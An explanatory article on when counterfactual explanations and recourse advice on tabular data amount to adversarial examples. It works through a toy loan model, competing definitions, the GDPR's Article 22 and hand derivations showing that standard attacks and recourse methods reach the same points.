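# When counterfactual explanations on tabular data are adversarial examples

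## Background: recourse, attacks and the true label

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have led a model to a different decision about them. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the same loan at a higher income. An adversarial example is also a slightly altered input that changes a model's decision, but the new decision is wrong. Researchers developed counterfactual explanations to help people who face automated decisions and adversarial examples to find out how models fail, yet much the same search produces both. On tabular data, the kind that loan, court and admission models use, a suggested change can therefore flip the model's prediction without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay.

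### Tables, scores and labels

In tabular data, each row holds one case, such as a loan application, and each column holds one feature, such as income, age or number of open loans. Unlike single pixels, columns have names and meanings, so a bank can describe a change in a feature to an applicant, who can try to make it.

A decision model for tabular data usually computes a score from the features and accepts if the score reaches a threshold. In the simplest, linear version, the score is a weighted sum of the features. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees compute it in more complicated ways. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) notes that tree ensembles perform well on tabular data and that industry uses them widely. In all of these models, the inputs at which the decision changes form the decision boundary.

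The model learns from past cases with known outcomes. For a loan, the outcome is repayment or default, and this is the true label, also called the ground truth. Experts assign the label when no outcome determines it. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that some inputs have no true label, because they are unrealistic or because even experts disagree about them. True labels also have a decision boundary. A model with good test results has a boundary close to the true one where past cases were plentiful, but elsewhere the two can differ unnoticed.

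### Explanations for people, attacks on models

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations during a legal debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Laypeople can make little sense of a neural network's inner workings, and companies have reasons to keep them secret. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes only how the decision depends on facts about the person. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000.

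They gave such statements three aims: to help a person understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change to get a better result from the current model. The third aim grew into its own field, called recourse, in which a counterfactual is offered as advice. A counterfactual has to meet more requirements for recourse than for the other two aims. Suppose the nearest input that the model would accept differs from the original input, called the factual, only in the applicant's race. This counterfactual is useless as advice but excellent evidence for a complaint, because it shows that the decision depends on race.

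Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that these statements "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality", where S is whoever or whatever makes the judgement. In their example, S trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual "If you were not a Capricorn, S would not trust you" is then correct, but it gives no information about who deserves trust.

Adversarial examples come from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried. One set of altered photographs looked unchanged to a human eye, but the network labelled them all ostriches. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different settings or training data, which suggested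 that the fault was not specific to one model.

Tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has n features whose weights have average size m, moving every feature by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε·m·n. The effect is smaller for tables with few columns. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, whereas the tables that Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) assembled for *RecourseBench*, a comparison of 27 recourse methods, have between 7 and 51 columns after encoding. With 7 columns and the same ε and m, the possible shift is about a hundred times smaller than for the digit. A change that flips a decision on a table will therefore often be large enough for a person to see.

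Goodfellow and colleagues also used their examples for adversarial training, in which the developer adds perturbed inputs to the training data so that small changes no longer flip the prediction. This cut one network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Each perturbed image kept its original label, on the assumption, stated earlier by Szegedy and colleagues, that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what the picture shows. Under that assumption, if the prediction for the original image was right and the prediction for the perturbed image differs, the second prediction is wrong, and nobody has to check the true label.

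The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change, that leads the model to a wrong output. This assumes that the change leaves the true label the same, an assumption that does not carry over to loans. An extra £15,000 of income may well turn a bad credit risk into a good one, in which case the flipped prediction is correct. Freiesleben contrasts two ways a rejected applicant could get the loan. She could earn €5,000 more a year and pay off one of her outstanding loans, or claim on the form to have two more pets than she has. Both might flip the decision, but the second does not change her finances.

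### The objective they share

Freiesleben writes both searches as one optimisation problem, and so do Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*:

minimise over x':  d1(x, x') + λ · d2(f(x'), target)

Here x is the factual, for example the rejected application, and x' is a candidate replacement. The model is f, so f(x') is its output for the candidate, and the target is the output the searcher wants, such as "accept". The searcher looks for the x' that minimizes the sum.

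The first term, d1, measures how far the candidate lies from the factual. In work on recourse it represents effort and is usually called cost. Wachter and colleagues found that its form matters a good deal when they studied a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would bring students to an average prediction. For one student, with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance led to a grade-point average of 8.4, which no school awards. Exam scores span a much wider range than grade averages, so a large improvement in grades added relatively little to the distance. After they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the answer for the same student was a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. For general use they suggested adding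 up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short, whereas attacks on images more often spread a slight change over all the pixels so that nobody notices it.

The second term, d2, measures how far the model's output at x' is from the target. Wachter and colleagues used the squared difference, while Szegedy and colleagues used the classifier's training loss function.

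The weight λ sets how much reaching the target counts relative to staying close to the factual. At λ = 0 the best candidate is the factual itself, which has zero distance and leaves the output unchanged. As λ grows, the best candidate can lie farther from the factual if its output is closer to the target. Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step until the output is close enough. Szegedy and colleagues put their weight on the distance instead, so a small weight in their version has the same effect as a large λ. Many later authors drop the weight and require the candidate to reach the target. For instance, *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest point that the model accepts. This is still the same objective, with d2 infinite whenever the candidate misses the target.

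Methods differ in how they search and in what they add to the formula. A common addition is a plausibility term, which measures how closely the candidate resembles real data. The formula doesn't include the searcher's purpose, so a bank drafting a helpful letter can run the same computation as a fraudster who wants to know which lie to tell. It also omits the true label of x' and uses only the model f's prediction.

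### What "valid" covers

The standard test of recourse has the same gap. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who is told to raise her credit score by 50 points. The recourse was valid if she does so, reapplies and is approved by the system. Ahmed and colleagues compute validity as the share of cases in which f(x') equals the desired class. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) requires a score above 0.5. In this literature, "valid" means that the model's prediction flips, not that the advice is sound, as it would in ordinary English. Validity therefore carries no information about the true label.

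Besides validity, Ahmed and colleagues report the distance to the factual, the number of changed features, the distance to the nearest rows of training data (their measure of plausibility) and the running time. Given a trained model, one can compute all five of these usual measures without any true labels. On data about criminal defendants, the method of Wachter and colleagues reached perfect validity against a linear model while changing one feature on average. The features it could change include criminal history, but the validity score does not depend on whether a defendant with the altered record would really have stayed out of trouble. Ganesh and colleagues study a stricter requirement, that recourse should stay valid after the bank updates its model, but this too depends on models and not on true labels.

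To bring the truth back in, one has to compare f(x') with the true label of x'. Leemann and colleagues speak of non-adversarial recourse when the two agree. When they disagree, the recourse fits the description of an adversarial example: it is close to the factual, it flips the prediction, and the model gets it wrong. (Researchers dispute whether that last condition is what separates the two ideas.)

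### A loan with two rules

To illustrate the comparison, suppose a bank records an applicant's income and number of pets, a feature taken from Freiesleben's example. Income is standardised, so 0 is the average and each unit is one standard deviation. The applicant has income −1 and 0 pets. To keep the geometry simple, a search may set either feature to any number, including a fractional number of pets.

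Two rules apply to her:

- The truth: an applicant is creditworthy if income is at least 0.
- The model: the score is income + 0.4 · pets, and the bank's system accepts if the score is at least 0.

Income is a relevant feature because it affects the true label. Pets are irrelevant, but the model gives them some weight, perhaps because past borrowers with pets happened to repay more often. The applicant's score is −1, so the model rejects her, correctly according to the first rule.

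The applicant now asks what she should change. Some changes to her application may satisfy only the model, while others may also satisfy the true rule for who repays. In this example, we can tell them apart by comparing the two rules directly. A real bank has the model, but it knows the true rule only through its records of who repaid.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments on this question use a handful of public tables:

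- German Credit has 1,000 rows on bank customers from 1973 to 1975, each with a label for good or bad credit risk.
- HELOC holds applications by American homeowners for credit secured on their homes, which the scoring company FICO collected; the label is "Bad" if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.
- COMPAS, named after software that US courts use to assess defendants, covers about 7,200 people in Broward County, Florida, and records whether they reoffended within two years.
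- Adult has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US population survey, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is high or low.
- Law School Admission describes students at US law schools by features such as exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex, and the label is usually their average grade in the first year.

The last name is misleading, because students in that version of the data have already been admitted. The same name is also used for data with different labels, so results reported under it may not concern the same question. In the version that Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, the label is whether a student passed the bar exam. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses a different "Law School" table, with over 100,000 applications, in which the label is admission.

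In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the three most common datasets. They doubted that any of the three should be used as a general benchmark, citing contrived tasks, noisy data, serious coding mistakes and the data's age. Ganesh and colleagues complain that there are too few tabular datasets on which recourse is meaningful. They count HELOC among the better ones because people have a reason to improve their creditworthiness.

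Even a table without errors gives true labels only for people as they were, and a counterfactual is a row that nobody has observed. The German records show whether the bank's customers were good risks with the incomes they had in the 1970s, but not whether the same customers would have been good risks with higher incomes. Testing recourse against the truth therefore requires another source for the missing label.

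## What makes a flipped prediction adversarial

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they acknowledged that security researchers already used the same computation. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class, finds what they call "a counterfactual by a different name". Yet an altered photograph explains little, while the statement about the £45,000 income is easy to understand and use. Researchers have attributed the difference to how the search measures distance, whether the altered input is realistic, whether its features mean anything to people, what the searcher wants, and whether the model is right about the altered input. Only the last of these depends on the true label.

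### Distance and possible worlds

Freiesleben traces counterfactual explanations to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, "if she earned more, she would get the loan" is true if she gets the loan in the possible world most similar to ours in which she earns more. Lewis admitted that he had never fully specified what makes two worlds similar, and that this was the theory's weak spot. In a search over tabular data, the distance function has to define that similarity.

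Wachter and colleagues thought that the standard attacks used the wrong distance functions, because these favour slight changes to many features over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply with an attack that changes a single pixel, which is enough to make the network misclassify most images. This change is visible to a person and involves as few features as possible, but it still doesn't explain the decision.

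The other difference Wachter and colleagues saw is that attacked images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They concluded that a counterfactual should come from a world that is possible as well as close. Browne and Swift point out that attacked images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can occur in our world. Freiesleben adds that completely meaningless inputs tend to lie far from the factual. The dangerous inputs are often realistic ones of a kind the model has not seen.

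The objection is easy to check on tabular data. The applicant in the two-rule example has an income of −1 and no pets. With three pets, her score would be −1 + 0.4 · 3 = 0.2, and the bank would accept her even though she is not creditworthy. Many households have three pets and a below-average income, so requiring the changed input to be realistic doesn't rule out this error.

Some researchers still use realism to decide whether a counterfactual is adversarial. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which works with images, treats a counterfactual outside the data distribution as an adversarial example because neural networks behave unpredictably there. This is a good reason to expect more errors on unusual inputs, but a model can still classify an unusual applicant correctly or misclassify an ordinary one.

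### Features that mean something

Browne and Swift reject both explanations and hold that the two computations are formally the same. They attribute the difference to semantics, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. People know what income and grade-point averages are, so they can learn something from a counterfactual about them. Even a counterfactual in which race is the deciding factor in a hiring decision explains that decision, although it also gives a reason to disregard the result. The redness of one pixel, by contrast, does not explain why a network labelled a picture "building".

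If this is right, image models need counterfactuals in more meaningful terms. Browne and Swift imagine one about a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps. If the neuron had been more active, the network would have labelled the picture "car". They concede that researchers have found few neurons with such a clear meaning. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes imperceptible noise from semantically meaningful change in images.

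If changes to meaningful features can't be adversarial, then no flipped prediction on tabular data could be, because every column, including the number of pets, has a name that a person can understand. Freiesleben objects that researchers have developed special attacks for tables, which would be unnecessary if counterfactual methods were enough. That is weak evidence on its own, since researchers may develop a new method for many reasons. An attack by Ballet and colleagues is a better argument. They asked experts which features they considered irrelevant to a decision, then concentrated the changes on those features to make the model err. The columns all had meanings, so a person could understand what changed even when the model's new prediction was wrong.

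### Aims and presentation

Other researchers distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by the purpose of the search. Freiesleben cites Verma and colleagues, who say that an attack's change must go unnoticed, while an explanation should change few features, in ways the person can carry out. Grath and colleagues contrast explaining a decision with merely flipping it, since explanations point out what changed and attacks hide it. This distinction is still common. For example, *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs crafted to harm the model and counterfactual examples as inputs generated to understand it.

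Freiesleben accepts these as observations about how people use the two searches but not as definitions, because the same person can want either set of properties. An applicant may ask for a counterfactual to learn how to deceive the bank, and an attacker may prefer realistic inputs because they attract less attention. Freiesleben thinks a definition should apply to the input regardless of what the searcher intends.

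Recourse also gives a practical reason to leave intentions out of the definition of adversarial examples. A well-meaning bank might run a search and advise the applicant to get three pets. If an adversarial example required an intention to deceive, this advice would not count as one, yet the model would make the same mistake about her as about a fraudster who invented the pets. The intention matters for deciding who is to blame but doesn't affect whether she can repay.

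### The perfect classifier

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that assigns the true label to every input that has one. Starting from a picture of a 3, a search can still find a similar picture that the classifier labels 9. This new picture is a counterfactual, and it really does show a 9 because the classifier is always right. Since the classifier can't be fooled, it has no adversarial examples.

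The bank's model would be perfect in this sense if it gave no weight to pets. Its score would then equal income, so the applicant could get the loan only by raising her income to at least 0, which would also make her creditworthy.

The argument assumes that an adversarial example involves an error. Someone who uses the term for any small change that flips a prediction could reply that the perfect classifier has many adversarial examples, all correctly labelled. Freiesleben answers that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it offers no means of attack. Browne and Swift's own description supports this, since they write that adversarial examples cause a network to "confidently misclassify". However, the formula on which they base the equivalence does not require an error. They have shown that the two searches are the same, but not that people use them to look for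 the same things.

The thought experiment settles a question about meaning but doesn't show how often a real search returns an error. Freiesleben argues that errors should be common for images, where many inputs are unlike the model's training data, and less common for tables.

Freiesleben's second distinction is how close the new input must be to the original. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different prediction, or tied for closest, while an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance ε. Suppose a model denies a woman a loan but would approve it if her salary were higher. Raising her salary by the same amount and changing her gender would also get the loan approved, but that isn't a counterfactual because the gender change is unnecessary. If the bank gave her that explanation, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. An attacker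 has no such reason to look for the smallest change, and inputs farther past the model's decision boundary often fool other models more reliably.

Under these two distinctions, some counterfactuals aren't adversarial because the model classifies them correctly, and some adversarial examples aren't counterfactuals because they lie farther from the original input than necessary. Freiesleben considers closeness less important than misclassification. An explanation that changes the input slightly more than necessary may still be useful, whereas a changed input that the model classifies correctly isn't an attack.

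Researchers still use the terms differently. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites Freiesleben's condition but divides the outputs differently in its own method. The method searches for counterfactuals while training a model, and a candidate counts as "mature" once the model gives the target class a high enough probability. Unfinished candidates from earlier in the search are reused as adversarial examples. This division is convenient because it requires no new true labels. But it depends on how far the search has progressed, and the model can also misclassify a mature candidate, as it would the applicant with three pets.

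### Three definitions

Leemann and colleagues keep the condition about errors and drop the one about maximal closeness. They write y(x') for the true label of the changed input and ε for the largest distance that still counts as close. Their definitions are:

- Recourse: d1(x, x') < ε and f(x') ≠ f(x). The change is small and the prediction flips.
- Adversarial example: the same two conditions, and f(x') ≠ y(x'). The new prediction is wrong.
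- Non-adversarial recourse: the same two conditions, and f(x') = y(x'). The new prediction is right.

When a decision has two possible results, every adversarial example is recourse, because recourse here means any nearby change that would get the model to accept, whether or not the change is good advice. Non-adversarial recourse is what remains after removing the adversarial examples, and Leemann and colleagues note that there may be none.

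Dropping maximal closeness makes more sense for advice on how to get a loan than for explanations of why the bank refused it. An applicant who saves a little more than necessary still gets the loan, and Leemann and colleagues call such recourse valid though possibly suboptimal. But their definition of recourse is less suitable for explanations, because the woman in Freiesleben's example would still draw the wrong conclusion about her gender.

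### The wrongly rejected applicant

These definitions are easiest to apply when the model was right to reject the applicant. To see what happens when it was wrong, suppose the bank raises its threshold from 0 to 0.2, but anyone with an income of at least 0 is still creditworthy. A second applicant with an income of 0.1 and no pets scores 0.1, so the bank wrongly rejects her.

If she gets one pet, her score rises to 0.5 and the bank accepts her. Her income is still 0.1, so she remains creditworthy and the new prediction is correct. By the formula, "get a pet" is non-adversarial recourse for her, although pets have nothing to do with repayment. For the first applicant, whose income is −1, "get three pets" is adversarial.

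With two labels there are four possible cases. In each row below, the cautious bank rejects the original application and accepts the changed one.

| True label before | True label after | Example | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad risk | Good risk | Income rises from −1 to 0.2 | Non-adversarial |
| Bad risk | Bad risk | Income stays at −1, pets rise from 0 to 3 | Adversarial |
| Good risk | Good risk | Income stays at 0.1, pets rise from 0 to 1 | Non-adversarial |
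| Good risk | Bad risk | Income falls from 0.1 to −0.1, pets rise from 0 to 1 | Adversarial |

Leemann and colleagues describe their goal more strictly in the text of the paper than in the formula. In the text, non-adversarial recourse also comes with "a changed ground-truth label". The second applicant's true label is already good, so it can only change to bad, and the bank would then be wrong to accept her. Buying a hamster therefore gives her non-adversarial recourse under the formula, but nothing can under the description in the text.

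The two versions agree whenever the model was right about the original application. If it was right before and after the change, and its prediction flipped, the true label must have flipped too. In the paper, the third condition is worded as a requirement that x, the original input, "is not misclassified", while the formula next to it is about x'. Requiring the model to be right about both x and x' would remove the discrepancy, but the definition would then no longer cover people whom the model wrongly rejected.

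If a change flips the prediction but cannot affect the true label, the model must be wrong about one of the two inputs, though the flip alone isn't enough to tell which. The model is wrong about the applicant with three pets after the change, and it was wrong about the applicant with an income of 0.1 before the change.

The difference also affects measurements. Leemann and colleagues ran their searches from every case in their test data, including those the model had misclassified. When the model starts with an error, a trivial change that corrects it counts as non-adversarial recourse. Some of the successes may therefore be weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

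### Advice or grounds for complaint

The second applicant needs the bank to reverse its decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this from recourse, which is meant to change a future decision and assumes that the past one was acceptable. A person who contests a decision suspects that something went wrong and wants the past decision changed. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that the person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. The information need not prove an error, but it must show a serious enough possibility of one to trigger a review.

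They argue that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes, because the features a decision-maker should not use are often ones that nobody can change at will. One of their examples is the real case of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To build a discrimination case, he needed to show that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He also had to show that his illness explained his low score and was irrelevant to the work, which no counterfactual could do.

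If one pet would have got the second applicant her loan, she also has reason to question how the bank judges creditworthiness. But the first applicant could make the same complaint about pets, and the bank was right to reject her, so the second applicant would still need evidence that she can repay.

Two of Huang and Grote's invented cases involve errors that are harder to find with counterfactuals. In one, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record overstates her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it happens to state a limit that she knows she already meets. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Her case also shows a problem with assuming, as the definitions do, that the true label belongs to a row of data. If the row is wrong, the model may give the correct label for it and still be wrong about Aisha.

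Yaojun is a vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would be different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a useful reason to doubt the prediction if he knows enough medicine to see why, but he might harm himself if he followed it as advice.

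People may need many counterfactuals before they find one that supports a complaint. For example, a model could reject a woman who is not white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. The decision-maker can also choose which counterfactuals to disclose, and has an interest in withholding those that could support a complaint. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own, with help from a case worker. They limit the number because unrestricted queries could reveal private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model.

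### Whose label is true

All of this assumes that the true label can be known. Even for loans, where repayment determines the label, the bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Two applicants with identical rows may also have different outcomes, with one repaying and the other defaulting. The true label of that row is then at best a probability, which has to be turned into "good" or "bad" with a threshold.

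Browne and Swift distinguish predictions about the world, such as the price of a house, from predictions that an institution uses to decide what happens to someone. For loans, bail and jobs, they write, "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If so, the model could never be wrong in these areas, and no recourse could be adversarial. Their claim is plausible where the label is itself a decision, such as whether a school admitted an applicant. It is much less plausible for loans, because the bank's decision to lend does not settle whether the borrower repays.

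Leemann and colleagues use human judgement instead. In their scenario, a panel of experts sees the application and the model's score, then makes the final decision. They write this as y(x) = g(x, f(x)), where g is the panel's judgement, and assume that the panel usually changes the score only slightly. They call the experts an "imperfect oracle" because some labels come from defaults on loans that the experts wrongly approved, so the experts' decisions are still judged by whether loans are repaid.

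Under this formula, the true label depends on the model. If the experts are overworked and always follow the score, y(x) equals f(x) for every application, and adversarial recourse is impossible by definition. The applicant with three pets gets her loan and the panel agrees that she deserved it, although she is no more likely to repay than before. When human reviewers supply the label, a low rate of adversarial recourse can mean that the advice is good or that the reviewers defer to the model. Telling these apart requires repayment records or reviewers who have not seen the score.

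An input with no true label can't be adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, because there is nothing for the model to get wrong. The impossible grade-point average of 8.4 that Wachter and colleagues obtained is such an input. It is a typical adversarial example by the test of realism, but by the test of correctness it is neither an adversarial example nor non-adversarial recourse. Leemann and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that y assigns a label to every possible input, so even rows that no expert could sensibly judge get a label.

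Freiesleben concedes that relying on true labels is a limitation, since they are expensive to obtain or unknown. One alternative is to check whether a change involves only features that do not causally affect the outcome. This requires knowing the causes instead of the label, which can be just as hard.

### Does a human have to decide?

Leemann and colleagues justify their expert panel with European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They infer that a model alone cannot make legally binding decisions and that complying with the regulation requires human oversight.

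This overstates the rule. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A loan is a contract, so a bank may be able to rely on necessity, and it can also ask for consent. In both cases it must offer the safeguards that Huang and Grote quote, which include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. A model can therefore lawfully make the initial decision alone, and a human may become involved only after an applicant objects.

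A decision can also fall under Article 22 even when a human signs off on it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The exceptions in Article 22 can still apply to such a score. But a panel that usually changes the model's score only slightly, as Leemann and colleagues assume, comes close to the situation the Court described, so the law might treat the panel's supposedly human decision as an automated one.

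Leemann and colleagues also suggest that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" can be read as a right to recourse. Wachter and colleagues had been more sceptical, arguing that the regulation contains no legally binding right to an explanation and gives little support to people who want to understand, contest or change a decision. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

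The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to it and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), and the proposal was due to go next to three-way negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In late 2026 it was not yet law, and the existing Article 22 still applied.

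For most of their paper, Huang and Grote set aside cases where a human reviewer makes the final decision, because these are harder to contest. A reviewer can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so the applicant would have to find out how the reviewer used the score. But the case for non-adversarial recourse doesn't depend on having a reviewer. If the model decides alone, the applicant with three pets gets a loan that she has to repay on the same income as before.

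## Derivations: attacks and recourse methods reach the same points

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compared two recourse methods with three attacks. They worked out where each search ends on a linear model and found settings in which a recourse method and an attack return the same point. A bank may therefore not avoid adversarial recourse by using only methods designed to give advice.

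We can check this by hand on the two-rule loan example. The applicant's score is −1 and the bank accepts at 0, so her score must rise by m = 1. The model's weights on income and pets are w = (1, 0.4), so ‖w‖² = 1² + 0.4² = 1.16. Each step below is written as (change in income, change in pets).

### Three attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the shortest change that alters the predicted class, measuring length in a straight line. A linear model has a flat decision boundary, and the shortest path to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, which here means in the direction of w. A step of t·w raises the score by t·‖w‖², so the step that closes the gap is:

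DeepFool step = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

The applicant's step is (0.862, 0.345), where 0.862 is 1/1.16. It raises her income from −1 to −0.138, leaves her with 0.345 pets, and brings her score to exactly 0.

The boundary of a neural network is usually not flat, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes. Since the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2%, which would give the applicant a score of 0.02. The procedure may miss the shortest change, but it came close in their tests. On one network for handwritten digits, the average change was 0.2 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image, and the older method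 took more than four seconds.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise a sum of two terms:

distance + c · loss

The loss is the amount by which the highest rival class outscores the target class, or 0 if the target class is ahead. Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions and found this one the most effective. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the loss becomes max(0, −2f) when there are only two classes, with scores f for the target and −f for the other. The applicant starts with a loss of 2.

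If the distance term is the squared length of the step, moving in the direction of w lowers the sum until the step reaches c·w or the score reaches 0, whichever comes first. With c = 0.5, the best step is (0.5, 0.2), which leaves her score at −0.42, so the bank still rejects her. For any c of 0.862 or more, the best step is (0.862, 0.345), the same as DeepFool's, because the loss is 0 at the boundary and going farther would only add distance.

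In practice, nobody knows the right c beforehand. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values by binary search, looking for the smallest one that succeeds. For each value they run 10,000 steps of Adam, a version of gradient descent. On images of digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. With a large c, gradient descent reduces the loss first and the distance only later, so it may not find the exact minimum that the loan calculation assumes.

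Projected gradient descent (PGD) has no distance term. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) fixes a set of allowed changes, for example all those that move no feature by more than ε, and searches for the one that gives the highest loss on the original label. At each step, PGD moves every feature by the same amount, up or down, depending on which direction would increase the loss. If a feature leaves the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the edge, which is the projection in the name.

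Suppose PGD starts from the applicant's own data, with a step size of 0.1 and ε = 1.2. Both weights are positive, so each step adds 0.1 to each feature and 0.14 to the score. The prediction flips at the eighth step, when her score reaches 0.12. PGD continues because it maximizes the loss rather than finding the nearest flip. After twelve steps it has moved (1.2, 1.2) and the score is 0.68. Further steps change nothing because both features have reached the limit set by ε. With ε below 0.714, PGD could not reach the decision boundary.

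PGD on a neural network can stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were nearly the same, although the resulting images differed. This problem doesn't arise with a linear model, because the loss is always highest at the same corner of the allowed set.

### Three recourse methods

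Pawelczyk and colleagues use the name SCFE, short for score counterfactual explanations, for the method of Wachter and colleagues when the target is a score instead of a probability. It minimises:

(score − target)² + λ · distance

Pawelczyk and colleagues multiply the distance by λ instead of the prediction term, so a λ of 0.1 in their formula has the same effect as a λ of 10 in the original. They write that λ should increase until the score reaches the target. That is correct for the original formula, but in theirs a larger λ keeps the result closer to the factual input.

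With a target of 0, squared length as the distance and λ = 0.1, the applicant's step is (0.794, 0.317). This brings her score to −0.08, so the bank still rejects her. The step is (0.463, 0.185) at λ = 1 and (0.855, 0.342) at λ = 0.01, and her score stays below 0 in both cases. Close to the target, the squared shortfall is so small that reducing it further would lower the objective by less than the extra distance would raise it. Raising the weight on the prediction step by step, as Wachter and colleagues do, narrows the shortfall. Another option is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the step is (0.873, 0.349) and the score is 0.01, so the bank accepts her.

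Wachter and colleagues search with Adam, as Carlini and Wagner do. They start from several random points, keep the best result, and suggest offering the others as alternative explanations. Gradient descent treats categories as ordinary numbers, which can produce meaningless answers. The law school data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

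DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, produces several alternatives on purpose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published it in 2020. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and minimises:

average of max(0, 1 − score) + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

DiCE measures diversity by computing the similarity of each pair of counterfactuals, 1/(1 + distance), and taking the determinant of the table of similarities. For two counterfactuals, this is 1 minus the square of their similarity. If both raise the applicant's income by 1.0, their diversity is 0. If one adds 2.5 pets instead, the distance between them, measured as total absolute change, is 3.5 and their diversity is 0.95. The search stops when the sum has settled and all the counterfactuals are valid, or after 5,000 steps.

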